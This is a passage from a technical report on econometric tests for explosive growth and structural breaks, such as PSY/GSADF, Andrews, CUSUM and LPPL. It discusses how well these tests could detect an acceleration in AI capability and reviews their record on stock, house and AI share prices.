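Adding a trend term doesn't solve this problem, because the regression can't separate an effect of the level from an effect of time. In the six points above, time explains 97% of the variation in the level, which leaves 3% for estimating the slope. Adding the trend term raises the standard error from 0.06 to 0.31 and turns the slope estimate negative.

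Caravello and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yu in which the GSADF test raised too many alarms when a series changed from a random walk to noise around a quadratic trend. Those were false alarms for economists looking for an explosive root in prices. In a logged AI series, an upward-bending quadratic trend is superexponential growth, so the same alarms would be correct, even though the series has no explosive root. An AI analyst should treat a PSY alarm as evidence that growth has sped up in some way, without drawing strong conclusions from the estimated root.

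### Testing for a slope break directly

If growth may have changed only once, it makes sense to test for a single slope break. In a random walk with drift, this is a shift in the average growth rate. If the break date is known, the analyst can compare the averages before and after it. But an analyst who searches the data for the most convincing date will usually find one, even if the average growth rate never changed.

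The econometrician Donald Andrews published the standard solution in 1993. His test measures the evidence for a break at each candidate date, takes the largest value, and compares it with a threshold that accounts for searching many dates. For a shift in a single average, the 5% threshold is 3.84 if the analyst fixed the date in advance and about 8.7 if the test searches the middle 70% of the sample. The test leaves out the first and last 15% because an average over very few observations is unreliable.

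That exclusion delays detection in live use. If an analyst has 60 months of data from before a break, the search can't include the break until it is 11 months old, because until then it lies in the last 15% of the sample. If the monthly gain has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 and the shocks are about 0.10, the test has roughly an even chance of detecting the change at 11 months.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, and it adds another break only if the fit improves enough. Continuing acceleration would appear as a series of breaks, each to a faster rate. However, each segment needs a minimum length, so an analyst would have to wait through at least two faster segments to see that pattern.

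Both methods examine a fixed set of data. In *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), Chu, Stinchcombe and White showed that an analyst who keeps applying an ordinary test to a stable series is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Like Horváth and Trapani's monitor, their alternative uses a baseline period and a widening boundary.

The protection against repeated false alarms makes the test slower. In the version that Homm and Breitung adapted for bubbles, the 5% boundary after t months, including a baseline of 60, is

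√(t·(4.6 + ln(t/60)))

The detector adds up growth above the baseline average, measured in units of a typical shock. In the example above, if growth doubles as soon as monitoring starts, the excess is one unit a month, and the total reaches the boundary after about 20 months, when both are close to 20. That delay would be a serious drawback in a fast takeoff, although the total would reach the boundary sooner if growth accelerated more.

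Slope-break tests can also mistake a steady rise in the changes for a single jump. If the changes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a single step from an average of 2 to an average of 5 explains 77% of their variation, so a test for one break would readily report a break. To tell the two shapes apart, an analyst has to compare how well they fit. In the earlier example of a true slope break, a step fits the changes perfectly, while the ADF line explains 71% of their variation. With real noise and only a few observations after the change, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

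The analyst also has to decide whether shocks are permanent. If they are temporary, fitting two straight lines to the logged level uses the data more efficiently than comparing average growth rates. But if they are permanent, the logged level is a random walk, which can wander in one direction and then another, so two lines will often fit it much better than one even though its drift never changed.

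### The choice of scale

Financial economists know what a dollar is. AI capability has no natural unit, and whether it is accelerating can depend on the scale. Suppose the odds that the best model answers a benchmark question correctly double with each new release. Progress is perfectly steady in log-odds, but not in percentage scores:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
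| Odds of a correct answer | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 7.11 |
| Score | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 88% |

The score rises by 8, 13 and 16 percentage points over the first three steps, and an ADF regression on those steps has a slope of 0.38, which looks strongly explosive. Over the last three steps, the gains shrink from 17 points to 10 and the slope is −0.23. The ceiling at 100% forces this slowdown. An explosive-root test on raw benchmark scores would therefore tend to indicate explosive growth while a benchmark is new and hard, and to miss any acceleration once models have nearly mastered it.

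Log-odds have no ceiling, but equal steps in log-odds may not be equal steps in ability. A composite index such as the ECI has the same problem, because its units depend on an assumed curve linking ability to scores. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the spacing between them, which could make a straight trend slightly curved or the reverse.

Analysts should trust a sudden break in slope more than a gradual bend, because it depends less on the choice of scale. If the rate of progress doubles overnight on one scale, it also doubles overnight on any other scale that is a smooth function of the first, because the conversion between them is almost the same just before and just after the break. Over longer periods the conversion can change substantially, so a gradual bend on one scale may not appear on another. Analysts should check whether either pattern remains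 after a reasonable change of scale.

### Irregular releases and records that never fall

The ADF regression doesn't account for the time between observations. Suppose capability improves by exactly one point a month, and a company releases a model monthly for three months and then every three months. The changes from one model to the next are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3. Regressing them on the level gives a slope of 0.26 and a t-value of 2.7, so less frequent releases look like explosive growth. More frequent releases have the opposite effect, since each model then improves less on the last. If AI research sped up and companies responded by releasing models more often, the test could miss the acceleration.

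Dividing each gain by the time since the previous release gives a rate per month, but the rates for closely spaced releases are very noisy. A monthly series could instead carry the current record forward until a new model beats it. The changes would then be zero in most months, with occasional large steps, unlike the normally distributed shocks that the standard thresholds are based on. Drawing straight lines between releases creates runs of identical changes that contain no new information. It also can't be used in real time, because the line after the latest model depends on the next release.

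A frontier series includes only new records, so every change in it is positive. A series that only rises will usually have a large drift compared with its shocks, which makes the drift problem close to unavoidable in frontier data.

The frontier also depends on how many models developers test. If five models are equally capable and their scores differ only by random error, the best score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their true ability. With 20 models, it is 1.87 standard deviations above. Many new developers entering at once could therefore make the frontier jump without any improvement in the technology. A record set by luck then stands until a clearly better model beats it, so the frontier can stall for a while and then catch up in one large step.

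These series are also short. For 30 frontier models, the minimum window in the PSY procedure is

30 × (0.01 + 1.8/√30) ≈ 10 observations

If ten models a year set records, the smallest window covers a year, so every regression run during the first year of an acceleration would include models from before it began. Converting the data to a monthly series gives the window more data points without adding any evidence. If the 30 records came over 60 months, the formula gives a window of about 14 months, but only about seven models would have set records in that time.

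Nobody appears to have published a PSY test of an AI capability series. Caravello and colleagues list applications to the prices of shares, commodities, houses and cryptocurrencies, and economists who have tested for explosive behaviour in AI have looked at share prices. Applying the procedure to frontier models would require simulating new thresholds for about 30 unevenly spaced observations with heavy drift. The shortest series that Caravello and colleagues simulated has 100 evenly spaced observations, and the shortest in Phillips and colleagues' work on drift has 96.

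## False alarms, missed alarms and delay in simulations

Nobody knows the true growth path behind real data, so nobody can be sure which alarms were right. In simulations, researchers generate thousands of artificial series, choose whether and when growth accelerates, and count how often a test gives the right answer. The results apply only to series that resemble the artificial ones. Most published simulations imitate asset prices, and very few imitate AI progress.

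### When the assumptions hold

Phillips and colleagues started with the easiest case, random walks with constant volatility, independent shocks and almost no drift. The GSADF test's false positive rate was close to their 5% target, at 4.8% for series of 100 observations, 4.4% for 200 and 5.9% for 400.

To measure power, they used a type of bubble that the economist George Evans proposed in 1991. It grows steadily while it is small. Above a certain size it grows faster, but in each period it has a 15% chance of collapsing and starting again. With settings based on monthly American share prices, the tests detected explosive behaviour in these shares of the series:

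| Observations | SADF | GSADF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 56% |
| 200 | 70% | 83% |
| 400 | 83% | 98% |

A longer series contains more of these bubbles, so part of the gain comes from having more chances to detect one, whereas an acceleration in AI would probably provide only one chance.

Another of their experiments is closer to the AI case. A random walk of 100 observations becomes explosive 40% of the way through, with a root of about 1.06, and collapses after 10, 15 or 20 observations. The table gives the share of series in which each method reported at least one bubble:

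| Length of the episode | Original dating rule (windows start at the first observation) | PSY | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| 15 | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| 20 | 94% | 96% | 96% |

The simulated acceleration is large, which helps explain why these rates are so high for such short episodes. The series starts at 100 and a typical shock is 6.8. When the root rises to 1.06, the expected change jumps from zero to about 6.3 per period, almost as large as a typical shock. It then nearly doubles over the next ten periods. In a logged AI series with monthly shocks of 0.10, the equivalent would be growth that jumps from 0.10 to 0.19 a month and reaches about 0.27 within ten months.

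The rates also include some false alarms. Each series had one bubble, but the PSY procedure found about 1.24 on average when it found any. Sometimes it may have split the real bubble in two. Other times it must have detected one that didn't exist, because the 5% threshold applied to each date separately, not to the whole series.

### Changing volatility

The standard thresholds assume that shocks have the same typical size throughout the series. *Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2015) ran the sup ADF test on simulated random walks that break this assumption. When volatility rose sixfold, the test gave about 70% false positives instead of the intended 5%, almost regardless of when the rise happened. A temporary rise in volatility had about as large an effect, and a gradual rise over the whole series still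 produced more than 40% false positives. A fall in volatility made false alarms slightly rarer.

A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a series with small early shocks stays near its starting level and then makes a few large moves. If several of these happen to go in the same direction, the largest changes occur when the series is already far from where it started, as they would with an explosive root.

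The remedy that Harvey and colleagues propose is called a wild bootstrap:

1. Multiply each change in the real series by a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one.
2. Add up the results to form an artificial series. Its volatility is high and low at the same dates as in the real series, but it has no explosive root.
3. Compute the test statistic for the artificial series.
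4. Repeat this several hundred times, and raise an alarm if the real statistic is higher than 95% of the artificial ones.

In simulations with 200 observations, the wild bootstrap kept the false positive rate only a little above 5%, even when volatility rose sharply. It also lost almost no power compared with a test that used the exact threshold for the simulated volatility, which an analyst of real data could never know. On monthly prices of seven commodities from 2000 to 2013, the standard test found explosive behaviour in six at the 5% level, while the wild bootstrap test found it only in copper.

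AI frontier series could easily have rising volatility. If developers start releasing models less often but with larger improvements, monthly steps become more uneven even though the average pace stays the same.

The wild bootstrap must be modified for a series with drift, because the random multiplication removes the drift. If a logged series grows by 0.10 a month with shocks of 0.10, the artificial series will have no drift and shocks of about 0.14. A threshold calculated from these artificial series will be far too low for a series that grows steadily. An analyst could subtract average growth before step 1 and add it back in step 2, but Harvey and colleagues simulated only series without drift, so their results don't show how well this would work.

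More recent tests deal with volatility inside the test. *Testing explosive bubbles with time-varying volatility* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2018) uses weighted least squares, which gives less weight to volatile periods and can have much greater power. *A New Heteroskedasticity-Robust Test for Explosive Bubbles* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2024) estimates how volatility changes over time and removes its effect before testing.

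### Shocks that carry over

A shock in one month may also raise growth in the next. Pedersen and Schütte (2017), in *Testing for Explosive Bubbles in the Presence of Autocorrelated Innovations*, found that this can ruin the tests. The usual solution is to add recent changes, or "lags", to the ADF regression, but it works poorly in short series. These are the false positive rates of a 5% GSADF test with 100 observations:

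| Share of each shock that carries over | No lags | One lag | Sieve bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 97% | 47% | 6% |

In the simulations with carry-over, one lag is the correct number, but the test still gives far too many false alarms. Adding more lags increases them. Even without carry-over, six lags raise the false positive rate to 74%. The smallest windows have only 19 observations, from which a regression with six lags estimates eight coefficients. When the Bayesian information criterion is used to choose the number of lags, up to six, the false positive rate is 65%.

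The last column shows results for the sieve bootstrap, which Pedersen and Schütte recommend. It estimates from the data how shocks carry over, then builds artificial series with the same pattern but no explosive root. This reduces power somewhat in short series. When shocks did not carry over, the bootstrap version of GSADF detected 70% of episodes lasting 15 observations, compared with 75% for the ordinary version.

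Simulations of the GSADF test with three lags give conflicting false positive rates, and the conflict is unexplained. For 400 observations without carry-over and the same minimum window, Pedersen and Schütte report 17%, while Phillips and colleagues report 3.7%. Phillips and colleagues used a large-sample threshold, but it is slightly lower than their threshold for 400 observations, so it should have produced more false alarms. Anyone who applies the test to AI data should therefore simulate the false positive rate for the exact version they use.

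Carry-over is a particular danger in AI data because analysts create it when they draw straight lines between releases. If models come out every three months, each monthly change equals the next two times out of three, so successive changes have a correlation of about 0.67 even if the releases are independent. The sieve bootstrap can reproduce this correlation and the wild bootstrap can reproduce changing volatility, but neither can reproduce both. An AI series may well have correlated changes, changing volatility and heavy drift.

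### Testing again every month

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm, even though successive tests share most of their data. Suppose observations vary randomly around zero, and the analyst checks after each one whether the average so far differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. If the tests were independent, it would be 64% after twenty.

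The method of Astill and colleagues keeps this risk at a chosen level, but it requires a long training period. For one year of monthly monitoring with ten-month windows, it needs this much earlier data:

| Chance of a false alarm during the year | Training windows | Months of earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 228 | 238 |
| 10% | 108 | 118 |
| 20% | 48 | 58 |

An analyst with five years of monthly AI data would therefore have to accept a false positive rate of about 20%. But this rate doesn't depend on the distribution of the shocks, so it is more trustworthy than a nominal 5% from a test whose assumptions fail.

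The bootstrap of Phillips and Shi also controls false alarms over a whole monitoring period, and it doesn't need such a long history. An analyst can build its artificial series with a wild bootstrap, so that one threshold accounts for both repeated testing and changing volatility. But if the artificial series have too little drift, the threshold will be too low at every date.

### How late the alarm comes

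In the earlier CUSUM example, monthly growth doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 when monitoring starts, and the alarm comes after about 20 months. By then the series is two log units above its old trend, so the underlying quantity is about seven times its trend value.

If the growth rate instead rises gradually, by 0.01 every month, the alarm again comes after about 20 months, when growth is already three times as fast as before. The detector responds to the total gain over the old trend, which takes a while to build up when the acceleration is gradual.

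The delay is also longer when growth speeds up later in the monitoring period, because the alarm boundary widens over time. The CUSUM alarm comes about 24 months after growth doubles if the doubling happens two years into monitoring, and about 29 months after if it happens five years in. This fits Kurozumi's finding that CUSUM detectors have their advantage when a bubble begins early in the monitoring period. Restarting the monitor every year or two would keep the boundary narrow, but each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

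Econometricians are still trying to shorten these delays. *Real-time monitoring procedures for early detection of bubbles* (Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne, 2025) develops monitoring methods designed to detect bubbles early, because policymakers need time to respond.

### A simulated doubling of AI progress

Ho and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for AI. Their method combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale, and they wanted to know how soon it would reveal a sudden acceleration. They generated the data roughly as follows, with the example settings from their appendix:

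1. They spread 600 models at random over the years 2020 to 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then, for example, twice as fast. Individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
2. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original pace throughout.
3. They gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks. The score follows an S-shaped curve and depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which say little about how far apart two models are.

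They then treated the true capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the scores. They focused on frontier models, fitted two connected trends, estimated the date of the break from the data, and raised an alarm if the new slope divided by the old one exceeded a threshold.

The method detected a doubling two to three months after it began if noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise mattered most: raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a minority did. (The minority is 25% of models in the main text and 10% in the appendix.)

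Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the method detected it. A fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. This may be because the method needs a minimum number of new models before it can fit a second trend. At 60 models a year, only about 15 appear in three months, and few of them set records.

This speed comes with the 38% false positive rate mentioned earlier, which ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A rough calculation shows how such rates can arise. Suppose capability keeps growing at 0.35 units a year, and five record-setting models appear at equal intervals over three months, with a scatter of 0.05 units around the trend. A line fitted to those five points has a standard error of 0.25 units a year, so by chance alone it will be at least twice as steep as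 the trend about 8% of the time. If the scatter is 0.10, that rises to 24%. Searching for the best break date further increases the risk of a false alarm.

The alarm rule contributes to the problem because it uses only the ratio of the slopes, not their uncertainty. It can also miss real changes. When Ho and colleagues applied it to actual models, they found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so the rule gave no alarm. If the rate of progress has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 about half the time, however much data there is. A better rule would test whether the ratio is significantly above one.

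### Testing for a positive third derivative

Orban tested a detector on artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and "jolting" growth, where jolting means that the third derivative is positive. The detector smooths the series, estimates its derivatives, and looks at the height, shape and duration of any peak. It gave these results:

| Noise | Jolts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
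| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

The false positive rate is much lower than in Ho and colleagues' experiment, but the two rates aren't comparable. The paper doesn't give the size of "low" or "high" noise and refers to a code repository for the settings. In every row, the share of missed jolts equals the share of false positives, which suggests that Orban tuned the detector to balance the two errors. A detector tuned on one set of artificial series may do worse on others. The summary results also don't include detection delay.

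A bigger problem is that plain exponential growth also meets Orban's criterion, so it is unclear why an alarm on an exponential series should count as false. If a model's log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly rise at a steady rate, its percentage score has a positive third derivative below 21% and above 79%. A detector that used only this criterion could therefore also report a jolt on a nearly solved benchmark, where scores are levelling off.

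A third derivative is also hard to estimate. Take the series 100, 110, 132, 171.6, which grows by 10%, 20% and 30%, and suppose each value has a random error of 1%. The third difference, which approximates the third derivative, is 5.6 with a standard error of 5.5, so it is indistinguishable from zero. But the second gain in the logarithm exceeds the first by 0.087 with a standard error of 0.024, which is strong evidence of acceleration from only three values. Smoothing reduces the noise, but Orban uses a filter that normally needs data on both sides of a point, and the newest point has no data after it.

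### How realistic the artificial AI data are

Real models scatter more than the simulated ones in Ho and colleagues' example settings. The simulated scatter is 0.05, which is about one month of progress at their estimated frontier growth rate of 0.55 units a year. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released three leading models within about a month. Their estimated capabilities were 2.29 for o3-mini, 2.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a spread worth more than four months of progress. The simulated noise is also normally distributed, but three of the four statistical tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the real data rejected normality.

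The artificial scores also satisfy the method's assumption that a single number determines how capable each model is, but real models have different strengths. Claude models, for example, do better on coding benchmarks than their overall capability would predict, and worse on a benchmark that requires recognising places from images. If developers shifted their effort towards skills that many benchmarks measure, the index could accelerate without any change in the overall pace of progress.

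The number of models is more realistic. The simulation has 60 a year, and the real dataset has 179 in total, mostly from 2023 to 2025. But the simulation has seven years of steady progress before the acceleration, which gives a much more precise estimate of the old trend than three years can. It also spreads releases evenly on average, whereas developers often release models in clusters.

The results may depend most on the assumed shape of the acceleration. Every simulated acceleration in this experiment is a sudden slope break between two straight lines, which is the pattern the method is designed to detect. If the growth rate instead rose evenly and took a year to double, it would average only 1.5 times the old rate over that year. The method would probably not reach an alarm threshold of 2 until well into the second year, unless it placed the break late enough to isolate the fastest growth.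 Orban simulated different shapes but used no real data, and suggests that a real test would need benchmarks with at least five years of results.

### How much data the methods need

The amount of data a test needs depends mainly on how large the acceleration is compared with the noise. The next table uses the running example, in which growth doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 a month after 60 months of steady growth. It shows roughly how many months must pass before each method has an even chance of detecting the change, with a false positive rate of 5%:

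| Typical shock | Known date, temporary shocks | Known date, permanent shocks | One search for a break | CUSUM monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 14 | about 80 | 47 |

The columns for a known date show the best case, where the analyst has a reason to expect a change in a particular month and tests only once. The search for a break uses Andrews's test, which takes at least 11 months to detect a change here because it leaves out the newest data. Only the CUSUM column accounts for testing every month.

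The results depend on the increase in growth divided by the typical shock, so the bottom row also applies if shocks are 0.10 and growth rises by only half, from 0.10 to 0.15. A change of that size would take years to detect if its date weren't known in advance.

If shocks are temporary, as in Ho and colleagues' simulation, detection can be fast even with a lot of noise, because each new model gives a fresh measurement of the same trend. If shocks are permanent, more models in the same month don't help much, and the analyst has to wait. Real AI progress probably has both kinds, since measurement error on a benchmark is temporary, while a new training method permanently raises the level.

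In this example, the PSY procedure needs more data than the simpler tests. In the middle row of the table, its statistic would take roughly three years to reach 4.1, the GSADF threshold for heavy drift. The procedure tests for changes that grow with the level of the series, and a slope break only partly matches that pattern. A strongly explosive series would trigger the alarm sooner, but no published simulation shows how much sooner for a short series with the drift and irregular releases of AI data.

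## The tests' record on stock, house and AI share prices

Unlike with simulated prices, economists don't know when a test should raise an alarm on real ones, so they usually check the alarms against well-known booms and crises. This favours the tests somewhat, because a long price history contains many such events that an alarm could match.

### The Nasdaq in the 1990s

Phillips and colleagues (2011) applied the sup ADF test to monthly values of the Nasdaq index from February 1973 to June 2005. They dated the start of explosive growth to mid-1995, almost five years before the market peaked in March 2000. That was also about a year and a half before Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a December 1996 speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. The dating rule uses only the data up to each month, so an analyst could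 in principle have detected the explosive growth at the time. But the economists chose the method and the index after the crash.

An alarm in mid-1995 would have been far too early as a warning of falling prices. *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (Maghyereh and Awartani, 2025) reports that the index rose from 1,000 in 1995 to over 5,000 in March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002. This left it at about 1,100, so even after the crash it was no lower than in 1995.

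The start date also depends heavily on the version of the test. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the PSY procedure on the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq from 1975 to 2005. Their version gave a one-month alarm in May 1996 and another alarm from November 1999 to March 2000, so its only lasting alarm would have started four months before the peak.

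The evidence was also marginal. The GSADF statistic was 2.199, just above the 5% threshold of 2.175. When Chen and colleagues extended the data to 2025, the largest statistic was still 2.199, from the same years, but the threshold rose to 2.239, so the dot-com boom was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### The S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010

The main showcase for the PSY procedure is a series of 1,680 monthly price-dividend ratios for the S&P 500 index of American shares. Phillips and colleagues found a GSADF statistic of 4.21, well above the 1% threshold of 3.31. These are the main alarms after 1900:

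| Alarm | Months | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 1907 – Feb 1908 | 6 | Banking panic |
| Aug 1917 – Apr 1918 | 9 | Crash |
| Nov 1928 – Sep 1929 | 11 | Boom before the 1929 crash |
| Sep 1954 – Apr 1956 | 20 | Post-war boom |
| Jul – Dec 1974 | 6 | Crash |
| Mar 1986 – Sep 1987 | 19 | Boom before the crash of October 1987 |
| Jul 1995 – Aug 2001 | 74 | Dot-com boom and part of the crash |
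| Oct 2008 – Apr 2009 | 7 | Crash during the financial crisis |

Four of the eight alarms came during panics or crashes. An explosive root makes a series move away from its starting point faster and faster, in either direction. For example, the series 100, 99, 97, 93, 85 only falls, with changes of −1, −2, −4 and −8. Each change equals the previous level minus 101, so the regression slope is exactly 1, which means an explosive root of 2. A frontier series in AI can't fall, so it can't cause this kind of alarm.

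Alarms during a crash are of little use as warnings. The one in October 2008 came a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The alarms during booms came earlier, but their lead times varied widely: 11 months before the crash of 1929, 19 months before the crash of 1987, and almost five years before the dot-com peak. Another alarm came during the boom of 1954–56, which didn't end in a famous crash.

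Phillips and colleagues also found several briefer alarms. Only three alarms remained when they required each to last more than a year, and these began in 1954, 1986 and 1995. That rule removes every alarm that marked only a crash, but also the alarm for the boom of 1928–29.

Outside the dot-com episode, the alarms cover only slightly more months than chance would produce. The threshold has a 5% false positive rate at each date, so a random walk would on average exceed it in about 67 of the 1,332 months from 1900 to 2010. The alarms in the table cover 152 months, 74 in the dot-com episode and 78 in the other seven. Those seven match famous events, which is some evidence that they aren't just chance, but the statistical evidence is much stronger for the dot-com boom. The GSADF statistic of 4.21 comes from a window ending in June 1999, so it too is evidence about the dot-com boom.

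Other methods gave far fewer alarms on the same data. The original dating rule, which starts every window in 1871, found only an episode in 1879–80 and the dot-com boom. It dated the boom two years later than the PSY procedure did. After 1900, the CUSUM detector gave alarms only around 1929 and in the dot-com years. Adding three lags to the PSY regressions produced two extra alarms, in 1945–46 and 1969–70.

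### House prices as a warning of financial crises

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas runs a monitor of this kind for house prices. It routinely applies the PSY procedure to its International House Price Database, which contains quarterly house prices and household incomes for more than 20 countries. Income plays roughly the same role here as dividends do in tests of share prices.

The monitor reacts slowly compared with the pace of AI. With 50 years of quarterly data, the usual formula gives a minimum window of 27 quarters, or almost seven years. Housing booms often last for years, so the delay may be tolerable for house prices.

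Economists at Norway's central bank examined whether explosive house prices and credit help predict financial crises. The working paper, *Bubbles and crises* (Anundsen, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2014), covers 16 developed countries from 1975 to 2013. The journal version extends the data to 20 countries and to 2014.

Their models estimate the probability that a crisis will start between 5 and 12 quarters later. They chose that range because banks normally get a year's notice before they have to hold more capital, so a later warning would leave too little time. The predictors include credit growth, credit relative to GDP, and house prices relative to income. They left out share prices, which they considered too volatile and noisy to give early warning.

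The models had some predictive power even without a test for explosive growth. Anundsen and colleagues set the alarm threshold for an authority that gives nine times as much weight to missing a crisis as to a false alarm. At that threshold, their simplest model gave a signal in 80% of the quarters in the warning period before a crisis, and in 29% of normal quarters. Most signals were false because crises are rare, with only 26 in 1,880 quarterly observations. If every crisis had a full eight-quarter warning period, roughly one signal in four would be correct (about 166 correct and 485 false).

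Adding indicators for explosive house prices and credit improved the predictions. Accuracy can be measured as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than to a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In one set of models from the published study, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with the two indicators. With the other predictors held constant, explosive house prices nearly tripled the odds of a coming crisis, and explosive credit multiplied them by about five. But the number of countries also fell from 17 to 15, which may explain part of the improvement.

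The warning was strongest when explosive growth coincided with unusually high credit relative to GDP. This is probably the best evidence that alarms from these tests can predict something that matters, but it comes from using the tests alongside other indicators in a model calibrated on dozens of past crises. Nobody can calibrate an AI alarm this way, because there has been no takeoff.

The evidence on predicting share prices is mixed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites research which found that after an industry's share prices had risen sharply, a crash became more likely, but average returns were not necessarily lower. An investor who sold after every sharp rise would avoid some crashes but also miss some large gains.

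### The log-periodic power law model

The physicist Didier Sornette and his collaborators Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit took a different approach. They treat a bubble as a system close to a critical point, like a material about to change state. As Stella (2026), in *ECHO Equity Capital Hype Oscillation*, describes it, buyers imitate one another, the price rises faster than any exponential, and small corrections follow one another more and more closely. The equation for the log-periodic power law (LPPL) model is

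ln p(t) = A + B·(tc − t)^m + C·(tc − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(tc − t) − φ)

Here p is the price and tc is the critical time, when a crash is most likely. In a bubble, B is negative and m is between zero and one. The first two terms describe the acceleration, and the cosine term adds waves. If B is −1, m is 0.5 and there are no waves, the growth rate is 0.125 a month with 16 months left, 0.25 with 4 months left and 0.5 with one month left. The growth rate tends to infinity at tc, but the price stays finite. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before.

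Unlike the PSY procedure, the LPPL model estimates when the acceleration will end. Lin, Ren and Sornette, who support the model, tested a version with extra checks on the errors around the fitted curve. They reported false positives in only 0.2% of artificial series with changing volatility but no bubble. The rate could be much higher on real prices.

Critics of the LPPL model have concentrated on how it is fitted to prices. Its equation has seven adjustable parameters, and quite different values can fit the same rise almost equally well. Users therefore accept only fits whose parameters fall within certain ranges, which Johansen and Sornette derived from earlier crashes. Brée and Joseph tried this on 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008, and found parameters within the stated ranges for only seven. Maghyereh and Awartani preferred GSADF for AI shares because they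 considered the LPPL model sensitive to tuning. They also credited GSADF with avoiding false signals, but drift and correlated shocks often cause it to give them.

The accelerating part of the equation describes superexponential growth directly, but an AI frontier series never falls and has no waves of correction to help locate the critical time, tc. An analyst would have to estimate tc from the curvature of perhaps 30 points, and small changes in the latest results could move the estimate by years.

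### Tests on AI-related shares

Economists began applying the PSY procedure to the AI boom soon after share prices began rising sharply. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, tested the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. For the individual companies, they controlled for market and industry movements. Maghyereh and Awartani used daily data on 12 companies. Chen and colleagues tested the Magnificent Seven and, using monthly data, the Nasdaq.

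| Study | Series | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Nasdaq and Magnificent Seven | Jan 2017 – Jan 2025 | From December 2022, explosive growth in the Nasdaq and every company except Apple |
| Maghyereh and Awartani | 12 technology companies | Jan 2014 – Jan 2025 | Explosive episodes in 8 companies at the 5% level and 3 more at the 10% level |
| Chen and colleagues | Nasdaq | Jan 1975 – Dec 2025 | No alarm in 2020–2025 |

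The two results for the Nasdaq conflict. One likely reason is that the data series differ in length. Chen and colleagues used 611 months of data, which gave a minimum window of 50 months. Even the shortest window ending in December 2025 therefore began in November 2021, before technology shares fell steeply in 2022, and a fall inside the window makes a later rise harder to detect. A series that starts in 2017 allows a shorter minimum window, so the choice of starting year may have determined whether the AI boom counted as explosive.

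Even when the tests raised an alarm, growth was usually only slightly explosive. Basele and colleagues classified Nvidia and Tesla as mildly explosive in 2017–2021, but most of the roots they found were very close to one. In the later paper *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), Basele, Phillips and Shi reported clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven companies, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

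The daily data produced many short alarms. Maghyereh and Awartani dated 16 separate episodes for Nvidia between 2016 and 2024, nine of which lasted less than 21 trading days, or about a month. The three in 2023 lasted 8, 15 and 13 trading days, and the next lasted 168, from January to August 2024. An analyst watching live couldn't have known that it would last so much longer.

Maghyereh and Awartani say they tested the logarithm of the ratio of dividends to price, but Tesla, Amazon and Netflix paid no dividends in this period. The ratio for these companies would be zero, which has no logarithm, so it isn't clear what their reported statistics measure.

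Some of the literature on a possible AI bubble proposes tests without running them. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends applying GSADF and the LPPL model separately to chipmakers, cloud providers, AI developers and other parts of the industry, but presents this as an "illustrative" design. Its conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places rests on evidence about revenue, investment and valuations.

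### Why a share price can't stand in for AI capability

An explosive share price could reflect a bubble, rising expectations of AI, or both. Suppose investors learn that a technology will permanently raise a company's dividends by about 10%, starting 20 years from now. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, the log price immediately rises by about 0.056, the discounted value of the gain, and that contribution then grows by about 3% a year as the gain gets closer. A rational bubble in the same model grows at the same rate, so an analyst can't distinguish the two from the growth rate alone.

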